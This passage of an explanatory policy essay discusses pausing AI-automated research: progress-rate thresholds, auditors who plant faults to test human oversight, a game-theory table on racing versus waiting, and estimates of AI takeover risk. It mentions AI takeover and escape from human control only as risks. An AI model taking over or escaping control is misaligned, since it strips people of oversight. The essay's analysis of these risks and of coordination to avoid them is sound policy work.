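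The pace of progress is closer to the real concern but hard to prove. METR thinks Anthropic's pace could be 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If a law set the limit at twice the old pace, that evidence would probably be too weak for a regulator to prove a violation or for the company to prove compliance. Who has the burden of proof may therefore matter more than the exact limit. The Beijing group put it on developers. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds early-warning thresholds below the red lines, so that a developer would have to respond before the evidence was conclusive.

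A threshold could also be based on a direct measure of oversight. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that a better measure is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. An auditor could plant faults in a company's research and time the response. This test would flag a laboratory whose staff had lost track of the work at only 1.5 times the old pace, but not one whose staff were keeping up at three times. It wouldn't show how well staff catch kinds of faults that the auditor hadn't thought to plant.

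### When a rival doesn't stop

The most common objection to a pause is that it would hand the lead to someone else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the July letter's signatories agree that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. They therefore asked for international tools instead of promising to stop.

Whether companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think automated research is. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to hand their research over to AI. Winning the race is worth 10 to a company, a tie is worth 5 and losing is worth nothing. If either company hands over its research, there is some chance of a catastrophe, which leaves both with −10 instead of any prize. For simplicity, that chance is the same whether one company does it or both do. The table gives the average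 result for one of the companies.

| | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 5 | 5 |
| It starts and the rival waits | 8 | 4 |
| It waits and the rival starts | −1 | −3 |
| Both start | 3.5 | 0.5 |

At 10%, the company does better by starting, whether or not its rival does, although both would do better if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to wait needs to be enforced by a penalty, such as the loss of market access in the Beijing plan. At 30%, the company prefers to wait as long as its rival does too, so it mainly needs reliable evidence that the rival is waiting. With these numbers, the company's preference changes at 25%.

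Nobody knows how likely an AI takeover is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. The paper also analyses the choice between two parties as a game. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A company that agreed with him would want to wait if it could trust the others to do the same, but one that put the risk at 10% would have a reason to go ahead while the others waited.

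In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause related work, and resume only once they have adequate safeguards. This removes much of the penalty for being the first to find a problem. Coordination works less well across borders, because a government may not believe that another country's developers have stopped. Chan and colleagues therefore want work on verification to begin before there is an agreement to verify, and so do Fist and colleagues. Fist and colleagues would also try to extend the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, though China might see that as a reason to race harder.

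A joint pause could also favour whoever is ahead. When Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of a pause, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except its favourite.
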